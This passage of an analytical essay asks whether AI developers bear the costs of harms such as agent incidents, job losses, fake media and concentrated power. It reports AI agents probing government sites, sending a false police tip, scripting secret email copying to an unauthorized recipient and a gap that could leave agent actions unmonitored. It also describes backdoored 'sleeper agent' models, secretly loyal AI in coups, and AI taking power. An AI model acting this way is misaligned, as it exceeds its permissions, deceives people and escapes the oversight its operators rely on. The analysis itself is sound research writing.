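But incidents kept happening. In October observers caught Anthropic's models trying to get into government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorized recipient, although it never ran them. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups, reported in October that they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI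 told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes. It is hard to tell whether the companies became less careful or started to admit more.

Secrecy reduces the losses a company expects from an incident, but it would not make developers less afraid of dying in a disaster. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks. If only a third of serious incidents became public, a company that would lose $3 billion from each public one would expect to lose an average of $1 billion per incident, and would spend on prevention accordingly.

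The companies have some control over that fraction. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the events between July 7 and July 13. That window leaves out the earlier warning signs, which would show whether the company had been careless.

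Public pressure may outlast any single inquiry. In a recent poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

### Selling protection from hackers

Cyberattacks also bring AI companies business, because a model that can find flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them before attackers exploit them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a model called GPT-6 Cyber to customers of Daybreak Red, part of its cybersecurity program, after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back for months, can also find such flaws.

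Restricted access can therefore be a source of revenue as well as a safeguard. If a company sold access to its best hacking model to only 500 approved customers, at $2 million a year each, it would earn $1 billion a year and lose little by keeping the model from everyone else.

Even a breach can be an advertisement. When OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", it admitted a failure but also told security customers that the models were very good.

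This income wouldn't make up for a large attack by the company's own model. A 5% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company would be a loss of $75 billion, which would take 75 years to recover at $1 billion a year. But the company gains from attacks by other developers' models, so it has much less reason to want limits on everyone's models than to guard its own.

Privileged access may also speed up the race because it leaves the customers of slower rivals exposed, as in the earlier case of a company that repairs its own systems first.

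### Tan's prediction

Before these events, Tan doubted that a limited disaster, such as a power cut to hospitals, would slow the race. His one exception was a disaster bad enough to make the players and their regulators change the payoffs, through liability or a deal to share the winnings.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Its two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total and didn't cover the same work. Gan's three companies would lengthen takeoff by 51 months if they could choose their pace together. Even if each day of the pauses had delayed AI by a full day, the delay would be less than 2% of that. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Tan has been mostly right so far about the speed of the race.

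Tan's model has more trouble explaining why OpenAI paused at all. If coming second is as bad as he assumes, a company shouldn't give its rivals even 11 days. The likely explanation is that the losses from these breaches, including lawsuits, subpoenas and compromised research systems, fell mainly on the company that had caused them. His equations allow for restraint in that case.

They also suggest why the restraint was brief. In the earlier example with an 80% chance of safety, a penalty that the leader pays only after a disaster must be three and a half times the prize to cancel the advantage of going first. For a prize of $1 trillion, that is $3.5 trillion, about 700 times the largest total in the table of California's penalties.

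An attack that opened five datasets is a weak test of a prediction about hospitals losing power, and a more damaging attack might change developers' incentives. Reuters describes growing pressure on the government to protect the energy and banking sectors and the emergency services, and lawmakers are discussing a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. If Congress passed such a law after a serious blackout and the leading companies slowed down, that would fit Tan's exception. His prediction would be wrong if they slowed down for months without a new law or a large court judgment.

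## Mass unemployment and degraded information: does the damage reach those who profit?

OpenAI paused training in September because its agents had done things that nobody wanted. Mass unemployment and degraded information could instead come from AI that does what its buyers pay for. A system that does a claims clerk's work for a third of the price is a good product, and so is one that writes a convincing article in seconds. Neither directly endangers its developer's life, so the harm would deter developers only if it reached them in some other way.

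### How wages become AI revenue

Suppose an insurance company employs 100 claims clerks at $60,000 a year each. It replaces 60 of them with AI agents that cost $18,000 a year per job. The 60 clerks lose $3.6 million a year in wages. About $1.1 million of that goes to the AI company, and the insurer keeps the other $2.5 million, minus the cost of fitting the agents into its systems.

If AI replaced 10 million workers on these terms, AI companies would take in an extra $180 billion a year. A company that won a third of the business would gain $60 billion in revenue. If investors valued it at ten times its revenue, a founder with 1% of the shares would become $6 billion richer.

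AI companies already earn a lot. In September 2026 Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) near $70 billion, and in August Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Many customers buy AI to help staff they intend to keep, so not all of this money comes from replaced wages. But some of it may still come from staff budgets. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that employers were moving the money for some roles into AI whether or not AI had replaced the people in them, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026).

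### Whether AI is taking jobs yet

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

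This gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid more of them off. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. They also find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

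Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey to check whether AI had raised unemployment among new graduates, and found no significant increase. They expected summer 2026 to be the first in which enough workplaces used AI to affect this group. They compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because graduate unemployment always rises in summer. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

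Both results can be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but took a warehouse job counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, while the payroll data would include one fewer young programmer. The government survey also covers far fewer people, so it could miss a modest effect.

Something other than AI may have caused the payroll gap. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for this, as unemployment in 2026 was higher where people could work remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they account for remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for three years among young people with and without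 degrees, which suggests a weak job market rather than AI.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The researchers warn that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be to blame. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, and each missing job brought AI companies $18,000 a year, the total would be $27 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

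The newest figures are inconclusive. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was only 4%, and weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 announced job cuts that month, up from 1,265 in October, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The eleven-month total is less than a tenth of the 1.6 million layoffs that American employers make in a month.

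Bigger job losses may come later. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects one more calm year before AI starts to displace more workers. One of the bank's economists estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, mostly during recessions, when firms have historically cut routine jobs.

Amodei and Altman both kept building AI while they expected large job losses, so they can't easily claim ignorance. Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has happened. Amodei has since become more hopeful, and suggests that when AI does 90% of a job, people will do more of the remaining 10%.

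### Customers without wages

People who lose their wages buy less, so mass unemployment could eventually hurt the firms that caused it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* why firms might cause it anyway, even if they all foresee the harm.

In their model, *N* firms sell the same kind of product and each chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Replacing a worker saves the firm *s*. It also costs all the firms together an amount *ℓ* in sales, because the worker has less to spend, but a firm that automates bears only *ℓ* / *N* of that. Each further job is harder to hand over to AI, at a rate set by *k*. The firm stops when the next job is no longer worth automating, which happens when the automated share reaches

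(*s* − *ℓ* / *N*) / *k*

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

The insurer's numbers fit this model. Replacing a clerk saves $42,000. If displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, each replaced worker costs the firms $21,000 in sales. If *k* is $70,000, the firms would do best to automate 30% of their jobs. The last column of the table adds the AI company, which the model leaves out, and assumes it receives the full $18,000 for each automated job.

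| Competing firms | Jobs each firm automates | Extra profit per original job | AI company's revenue per original job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | $3,150 | $5,400 |
| 2 | 45% | $2,360 | $8,100 |
| 10 | 57% | $600 | $10,260 |
| 100 | 60% | $60 | $10,750 |

With 100 competitors, the firms lay off twice as many people as would be best for them and end up with almost no extra profit. The AI company that sells to them earns about twice as much as it would if they had shown restraint.

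A slump would reduce the AI company's other sales, but probably by much less than the company gained from replacing workers. If 10 million people each lost 70% of a $60,000 wage, they would have $420 billion a year less to spend, about 2% of US consumer spending. A company with $70 billion in revenue might lose 2% of that, or $1.4 billion, while gaining $60 billion from the replaced jobs. Its sales would have to fall by more than 85% for the loss to exceed the gain.

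A severe recession could still bankrupt an AI company that had borrowed heavily to build data centers. The model also assumes that nobody makes up for the lost spending, although central banks and governments usually try to. If they succeed, workers and customers are better off, and developers have even less to fear.

### Taxes and promises

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested several remedies in their model and found that only a tax on each automated job solves the problem. A tax on profits doesn't help, because a firm that keeps three-quarters of its savings still prefers larger savings. A basic income helps the unemployed but doesn't change the firm's choice. Giving workers shares in the firm reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

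With ten competing firms, the tax would have to be $18,900 per job, more than the AI costs. It would cut automation from 57% of jobs to 30% and nearly halve what the AI company earns from these customers. This is the only financial penalty so far that is large enough to change a developer's plans about unemployment, and no country has adopted anything like it.

In 2025, Amodei suggested a much smaller tax, perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. For a job that costs $18,000 a year to automate, the tax would be $540. If the customer paid all of it, automation would fall from 57% to 56% of jobs. If the government gave the money to the displaced clerk, it would replace less than 1% of the lost salary.

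Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a more generous scheme. Large companies would contribute 2.5% of their value each year in shares to a public fund, which would distribute the benefits to every adult. A company worth $1.5 trillion would contribute $37.5 billion in the first year. But after ten years its founder would still hold 78% of the original stake and want the company to grow.

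Both ideas need a law before they bind anyone. OpenAI once had a binding profit-sharing rule. From 2019 it capped what its first investors could earn at 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In a 2025 reorganization it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares. The nonprofit owns those shares outright, which is more secure than a promise, but it has no duty to use them to help people who lose their jobs.

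In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge could do a lot of good, but as a deterrent it works like a tax on profits. Founders still keep more if they earn more, and those who want to do good with the money have an extra reason to earn it.

### Public anger and attacks on executives

Voters can also cause developers to lose money. *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), an article on the conservative website PJ Media, reports that stocks fell sharply on November 4, the day after the midterm elections, on fears that politicians would restrict data center construction. A founder who owned 1% of a $1.5 trillion company would lose $1.5 billion if its value fell by 10%. Unemployment of 15% would presumably make voters far angrier than they are now. But developers can lobby against restrictions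 before then, and governments could come to depend on the few companies still paying large amounts of tax.

Unemployment might plausibly threaten a developer's life only by making people angry enough to attack, and someone has already attacked an AI executive. Before dawn on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police say the 20-year-old suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters. Authorities say he had traveled from Texas intending to kill Altman (CP24, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Nobody was hurt (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

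He has pleaded not guilty, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame about a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The study describes one other attack that month. Somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. Police have made no arrest. The researchers found neither a link between the two attacks nor an organized campaign.

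Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, also reports that gunfire struck Altman's house a few days later. The think tank doesn't include this shooting in its count of two attacks, so the shooting is weak evidence of anger about AI.

Neither of the two attacks seems to have been about lost jobs. The shooter in Indianapolis left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The man accused of attacking Altman's house had written a document about AI's danger to humanity, which also called for killing AI investors and chief executives and listed names and addresses. A developer who slowed down but stayed in the industry might have remained on that list.

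Suppose that mass unemployment gave a well-known founder a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in such an attack. For a founder who values their life at $15 billion, avoiding that risk is worth $1.5 million a year. Some executives' bodyguards already cost more than that, and the company usually pays. Other people also bear some of the danger, since prosecutors charged the suspect with trying to kill one of Altman's security guards as well. A founder who fears violence therefore has good reason to hire guards but little reason to delay a product that could earn billions.

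### Why cheap fakes pay

Degraded information also makes money for the people who cause it, though in much smaller amounts at a time. Suppose a website earns $2 in advertising for every thousand views. A video that costs $500 to make needs 250,000 views to break even, while one that costs 50 cents needs 250. Somebody can make 1,000 fake videos for the price of one real one and profit if a single video becomes popular. The AI company collects a fee for every video, whether or not anyone watches it.

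Fake videos harm viewers whether or not they pay for AI. If 1% of the videos they see are fake, they can believe every video and rarely be wrong, but if half are fake, they have to check each one or give up on knowing which are real. Their doubts also make it easier for a politician caught on tape to call the tape a fake.

### How persuasive AI is

An AI system that argues well can do more damage than one that just produces a lot of content. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

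In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

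| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When made to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

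The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants thought they had been lied to. This puts an honest speaker who takes the time to check facts at a disadvantage.

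In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. These results would give a charity good reason to replace its canvassers with AI, so the same product could take jobs and fill people's screens with persuasive messages.

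When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants had also agreed to take part in a paid survey, and someone who sees an AI's message while scrolling on a phone may not spend 14 minutes on it. But a company or political party that can afford one conversation per voter can probably afford to repeat it every week.

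### Model collapse

AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so if AI fills the internet with bad text, future models may get worse. This is the most direct way that degraded information could harm the people who profit from it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write new text. They trained the next model on that text, and so on for nine generations. Given the beginning of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

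The cause is partly a sampling problem. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37% (0.999^1000). If that happens, the next model has no training data about the disease, so its own output won't mention it either. This process removes rare facts while common ones survive, and each model also copies the mistakes of the one before.

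This experiment replaced nearly all the human text at each step, which no company has to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), went further and kept all the human text while adding each new batch of synthetic text to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error after *n* generations is at most

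1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the error of the first generation. This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. If each generation replaces the old data, the error instead grows *n* times, so after ten generations it is ten times as large as at the start, compared with at most 1.55 times if the data accumulates.

Dohmatob and colleagues are less optimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that adding more training data can stop improving a model even if only 1% of that data is synthetic. But this result assumes that the company doesn't separate good synthetic text from bad. AI companies do filter their data, and they deliberately train on some synthetic text, such as worked math solutions that a computer has checked. Their models have kept improving since 2024.

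Even if model collapse became expensive, any one company would have little reason to sell less. A company whose models write a tenth of the internet's synthetic text would still face the other nine-tenths if it stopped, and it would lose all the revenue from those models. Leading companies might even benefit, because they collected much of their data before 2022, when the internet contained little AI text, while a new competitor would have to collect its data from a more polluted internet. Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this first-mover advantage.

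### Paying for human writing

Companies can also buy text that people wrote. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's current revenue. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit, in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

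These costs are too small to deter AI companies, and most of them have little to do with degraded information. A company would need licenses for newspapers and books even if every article on the internet were true. Publishers may charge more as human text becomes scarcer, but even if OpenAI's payments to News Corp rose twentyfold, they would be less than 2% of its revenue.

### When the fakes show the developers

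Developers are also targets for fakes. Criminals have used fake videos of Musk for years to sell cryptocurrency scams, which cost the victims their savings but cost Musk little. A fake could also affect a company's shares. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon made the US stock market fall by about 0.3%, which would be a loss of $4.5 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The market recovered within minutes once officials denied the story.

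Fakes can even be good publicity for developers. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, Altman let other users put his face in their videos. One of the most popular showed him stealing computer chips from a store. Most people who appear in fakes haven't agreed to it, and many don't have millions of followers who would see a denial.

Marking AI content would help people recognize it. Hinton suggested in 2023 that everything fake should carry a mark, as banknotes do, but wasn't sure that this was technically possible (AFP's *'Godfather of AI' urges governments to face dangers* (2023)). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had developed a hidden watermark for ChatGPT's text but had hesitated for about two years to release it. Nearly a third of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival's product didn't. OpenAI also worried that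 people could remove the mark, and that it might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

So the users gave OpenAI a financial reason to leave its text unmarked. That reason would be much weaker if every company had to mark its text. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. If regulators enforce that rule, developers will risk a fine for leaving content unmarked, and those that comply won't lose customers to rivals in Europe as a result. People can still run an open-weight model that adds no mark, so the rule will work better against careless companies than against people determined to deceive.

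## Concentration of power: which developers gain and which lose?

Mass unemployment and fake videos do most developers little harm, but concentration of power could put one developer in charge of everyone else and leave the others living under a rival or a dictator. How much a developer has to fear therefore depends on who gains power.

### How a few people could seize a state

People who try to take over a country usually need a lot of help. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he hadn't done it. Within three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

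Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. A robot given Yoon's orders and not told to put the law first would have dragged the lawmakers out.

Someone with access to a model's training could also teach it to serve them in secret. The model would pass ordinary tests, and armies and ministries would install it without knowing whom it served. Researchers at Anthropic tested a simple version of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the trigger themselves, but an outside auditor wouldn't have that knowledge.

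Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The head of a company with an unreleased model might command the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers and strategists before anyone else had access to it. Mythos is nowhere near able to take over a country, but Anthropic withheld it for months, which shows that one company can have sole access to a powerful system for a while.

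Nobody has yet attempted a coup like this. Armies would first have to hand their weapons over to AI, which would take years and alarm many people. But a company head has two of the three advantages almost by default, because the company trains the models and uses them first.

The head would also be taking a personal risk. On the earlier scale, where the developer's present life scores 100 and death scores 0, suppose lasting power scores 150 for somebody who enjoys it and prison scores 20. An attempt is then worth making only if the chance of success is above about 62%. The plotter must also trust the AI systems that carry out the coup, and may have no people left to check them. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. Fear for their own life could therefore deter a reckless plotter, but better AI would reduce that fear by making failure less likely.

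### States and firms that no longer need people

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need human labor. Labor has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted.

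Power can concentrate without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than one that lets AI agents decide, so it loses customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace people who resist handing decisions to AI, and these could include the heads of AI companies. A founder who kept humans in charge might lose the company to investors who preferred faster decisions.

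Developers would probably keep their influence longer than most people. In the milder version of the argument, people stay rich through shares or public payments but gradually lose their say over the economy. Founders own a lot of shares, so they would be among the last to notice the loss. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Even a billionaire's money might then buy less each year, though perhaps not starting for decades.

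Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, not to a small group of people as most people who discuss concentrated power assume, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. In that case no developer would gain. But a founder who held back would hardly slow the process, since other firms would keep automating, so founders could do little to reduce their own risk.

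*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption is reasonable to question, because if millions of people lost their incomes, they might vote for governments that stopped the process, and firms with fewer customers might have less to spend on AI. Developers would then face angry voters long before they lost control to their AI systems.

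### Winners, rivals and staff

The head of the winning company has the most to gain. If that company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, the company's head could become richer than any government, or could put a friendly politician in power and tell him what to do.

The heads of rival companies could lose their businesses or their freedom, depending on how the winner treats them. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. Ma later gave up control of the company but remained rich and free. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and had financed opposition parties when police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and a state oil company took over most of his business. Both men were up against a government, but a developer who controlled a government could treat rivals the same way.

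Ordinary staff now have some power because their companies can't run without them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. If AI had done 95% of the work, about 40 loyal people could have kept the company going, and the threat would have failed. Staff at the winning company would still own shares, but the shares would be worth something only if the people in power chose to respect property rights.

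If a government took over the laboratories, all of these people would have less control. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Developers might stay on as well-paid employees, much as physicists did in the Manhattan Project. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, but it never reached him.

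The danger to developers would then depend on whether voters and courts could still restrain that government. A developer can't reliably escape this danger by holding back, because the government could take over a rival's laboratory instead.

### Why fear of losing makes people run faster

Suppose four company heads are racing for a lasting dominance that only one can win, and each has a 25% chance. Winning is again worth 150. One of them could cut back on safety testing, which would raise their chance of winning to 35% but add some risk of a disaster that killed everyone. The table shows how much extra risk of death that person should accept, depending on what life would be like after losing.

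| What losing would mean | Score after losing | Average payoff at the current speed | Average payoff at the higher speed, before the extra risk | Extra risk of death worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The winner leaves rivals alone | 100 | 112.5 | 117.5 | 4.3% |
| The loser gives up the company, as Ma did | 60 | 82.5 | 91.5 | 9.8% |
| The loser goes to prison, as Khodorkovsky did | 20 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 19.8% |
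| The winner has rivals killed | 0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 28.6% |

Someone who expects prison if a rival wins should accept more than four times as much extra danger as someone who trusts whoever wins. Both value their lives equally, but the one who fears prison has less to lose from an accident because losing the race would already be so bad. If all four competitors speed up, each again has a 25% chance of winning, and all of them face the extra danger.

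In the second and third rows, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each of the four would be better off if nobody raced (100) but worse off if it quit alone (60 or 20). The winner suffers none of the harm, as in the earlier case of a disaster that hurt only the follower, and this makes leading more attractive.

The danger is smaller than the numbers imply if nobody can win total dominance. Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella may expect several companies to share the market. If so, they would lose only some profits by coming second, and their position would be closer to the first row, where speed is worth much less.

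### The fight over OpenAI

Some developers have feared a single winner for years. In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that they, too, worried Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they didn't want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

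Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. In between, seven other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. Their reasons varied but included distrust of the people in charge, and each departure led to a new competitor.

In the lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's purpose as a nonprofit. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

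The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had done anything wrong, but the trial embarrassed Altman. WTOP News' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness that preceded his 2023 dismissal.

xAI's own suit against OpenAI over trade secrets failed the next month. A San Francisco judge said xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

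Altman personally risked at most his job and some money in these cases. Musk, as a competitor, also had reasons to sue, and OpenAI's lawyer called the first case an attempt to sabotage a rival. A court order to remove Altman could have reduced Altman's power while increasing Musk's.

### Who can dismiss the head of an AI company

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it will avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to AGI first. This promise addresses the fear in the table, because a company that expects to join the winner has less reason to race. But OpenAI decides which projects count, and it has continued to compete with companies founded by its former employees.

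Company boards have more practical power, though how much varies.

| Company | Who could dismiss its head |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A board whose members the OpenAI nonprofit appoints |
| Anthropic | A board, most of whose members a trust without a financial stake can choose (under the 2023 design) |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet, whose founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | In practice nobody, because Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes |

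OpenAI's old board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back as CEO within five days, so a formal right to dismiss somebody may mean little when staff and investors object. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hasn't faced a comparable fight.

A selfish company head might resist a strong board because it makes them more likely to lose their job, but it could also make them safer. If rivals believed that a board could stop the winner from sending them to prison, they would have less reason to cut corners. In the table, the extra risk of death they should accept is half as large in the second row as in the third. This also protects the company head, because a rival's accident could kill everyone. But the rivals have to believe in the board's power, and they may doubt it because OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

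### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Brockman, Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others attended but didn't sign. The one-page document asks for four layers of control:

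1. Internal controls on what models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

At Meta, a board committee may do little to limit Mark Zuckerberg's power, because he can outvote all other shareholders combined when they elect the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government doesn't appoint the auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditors.

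The wording is also poorly suited to this kind of catastrophe. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as promising to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended". A model secretly loyal to the head of the company would be behaving as he intended. An auditor could look for hidden loyalties anyway, but the four layers don't require it.

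Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since agreed to some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on December 3 that they would hire auditors by the end of 2026 and "aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

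### The Super Intelligence Force

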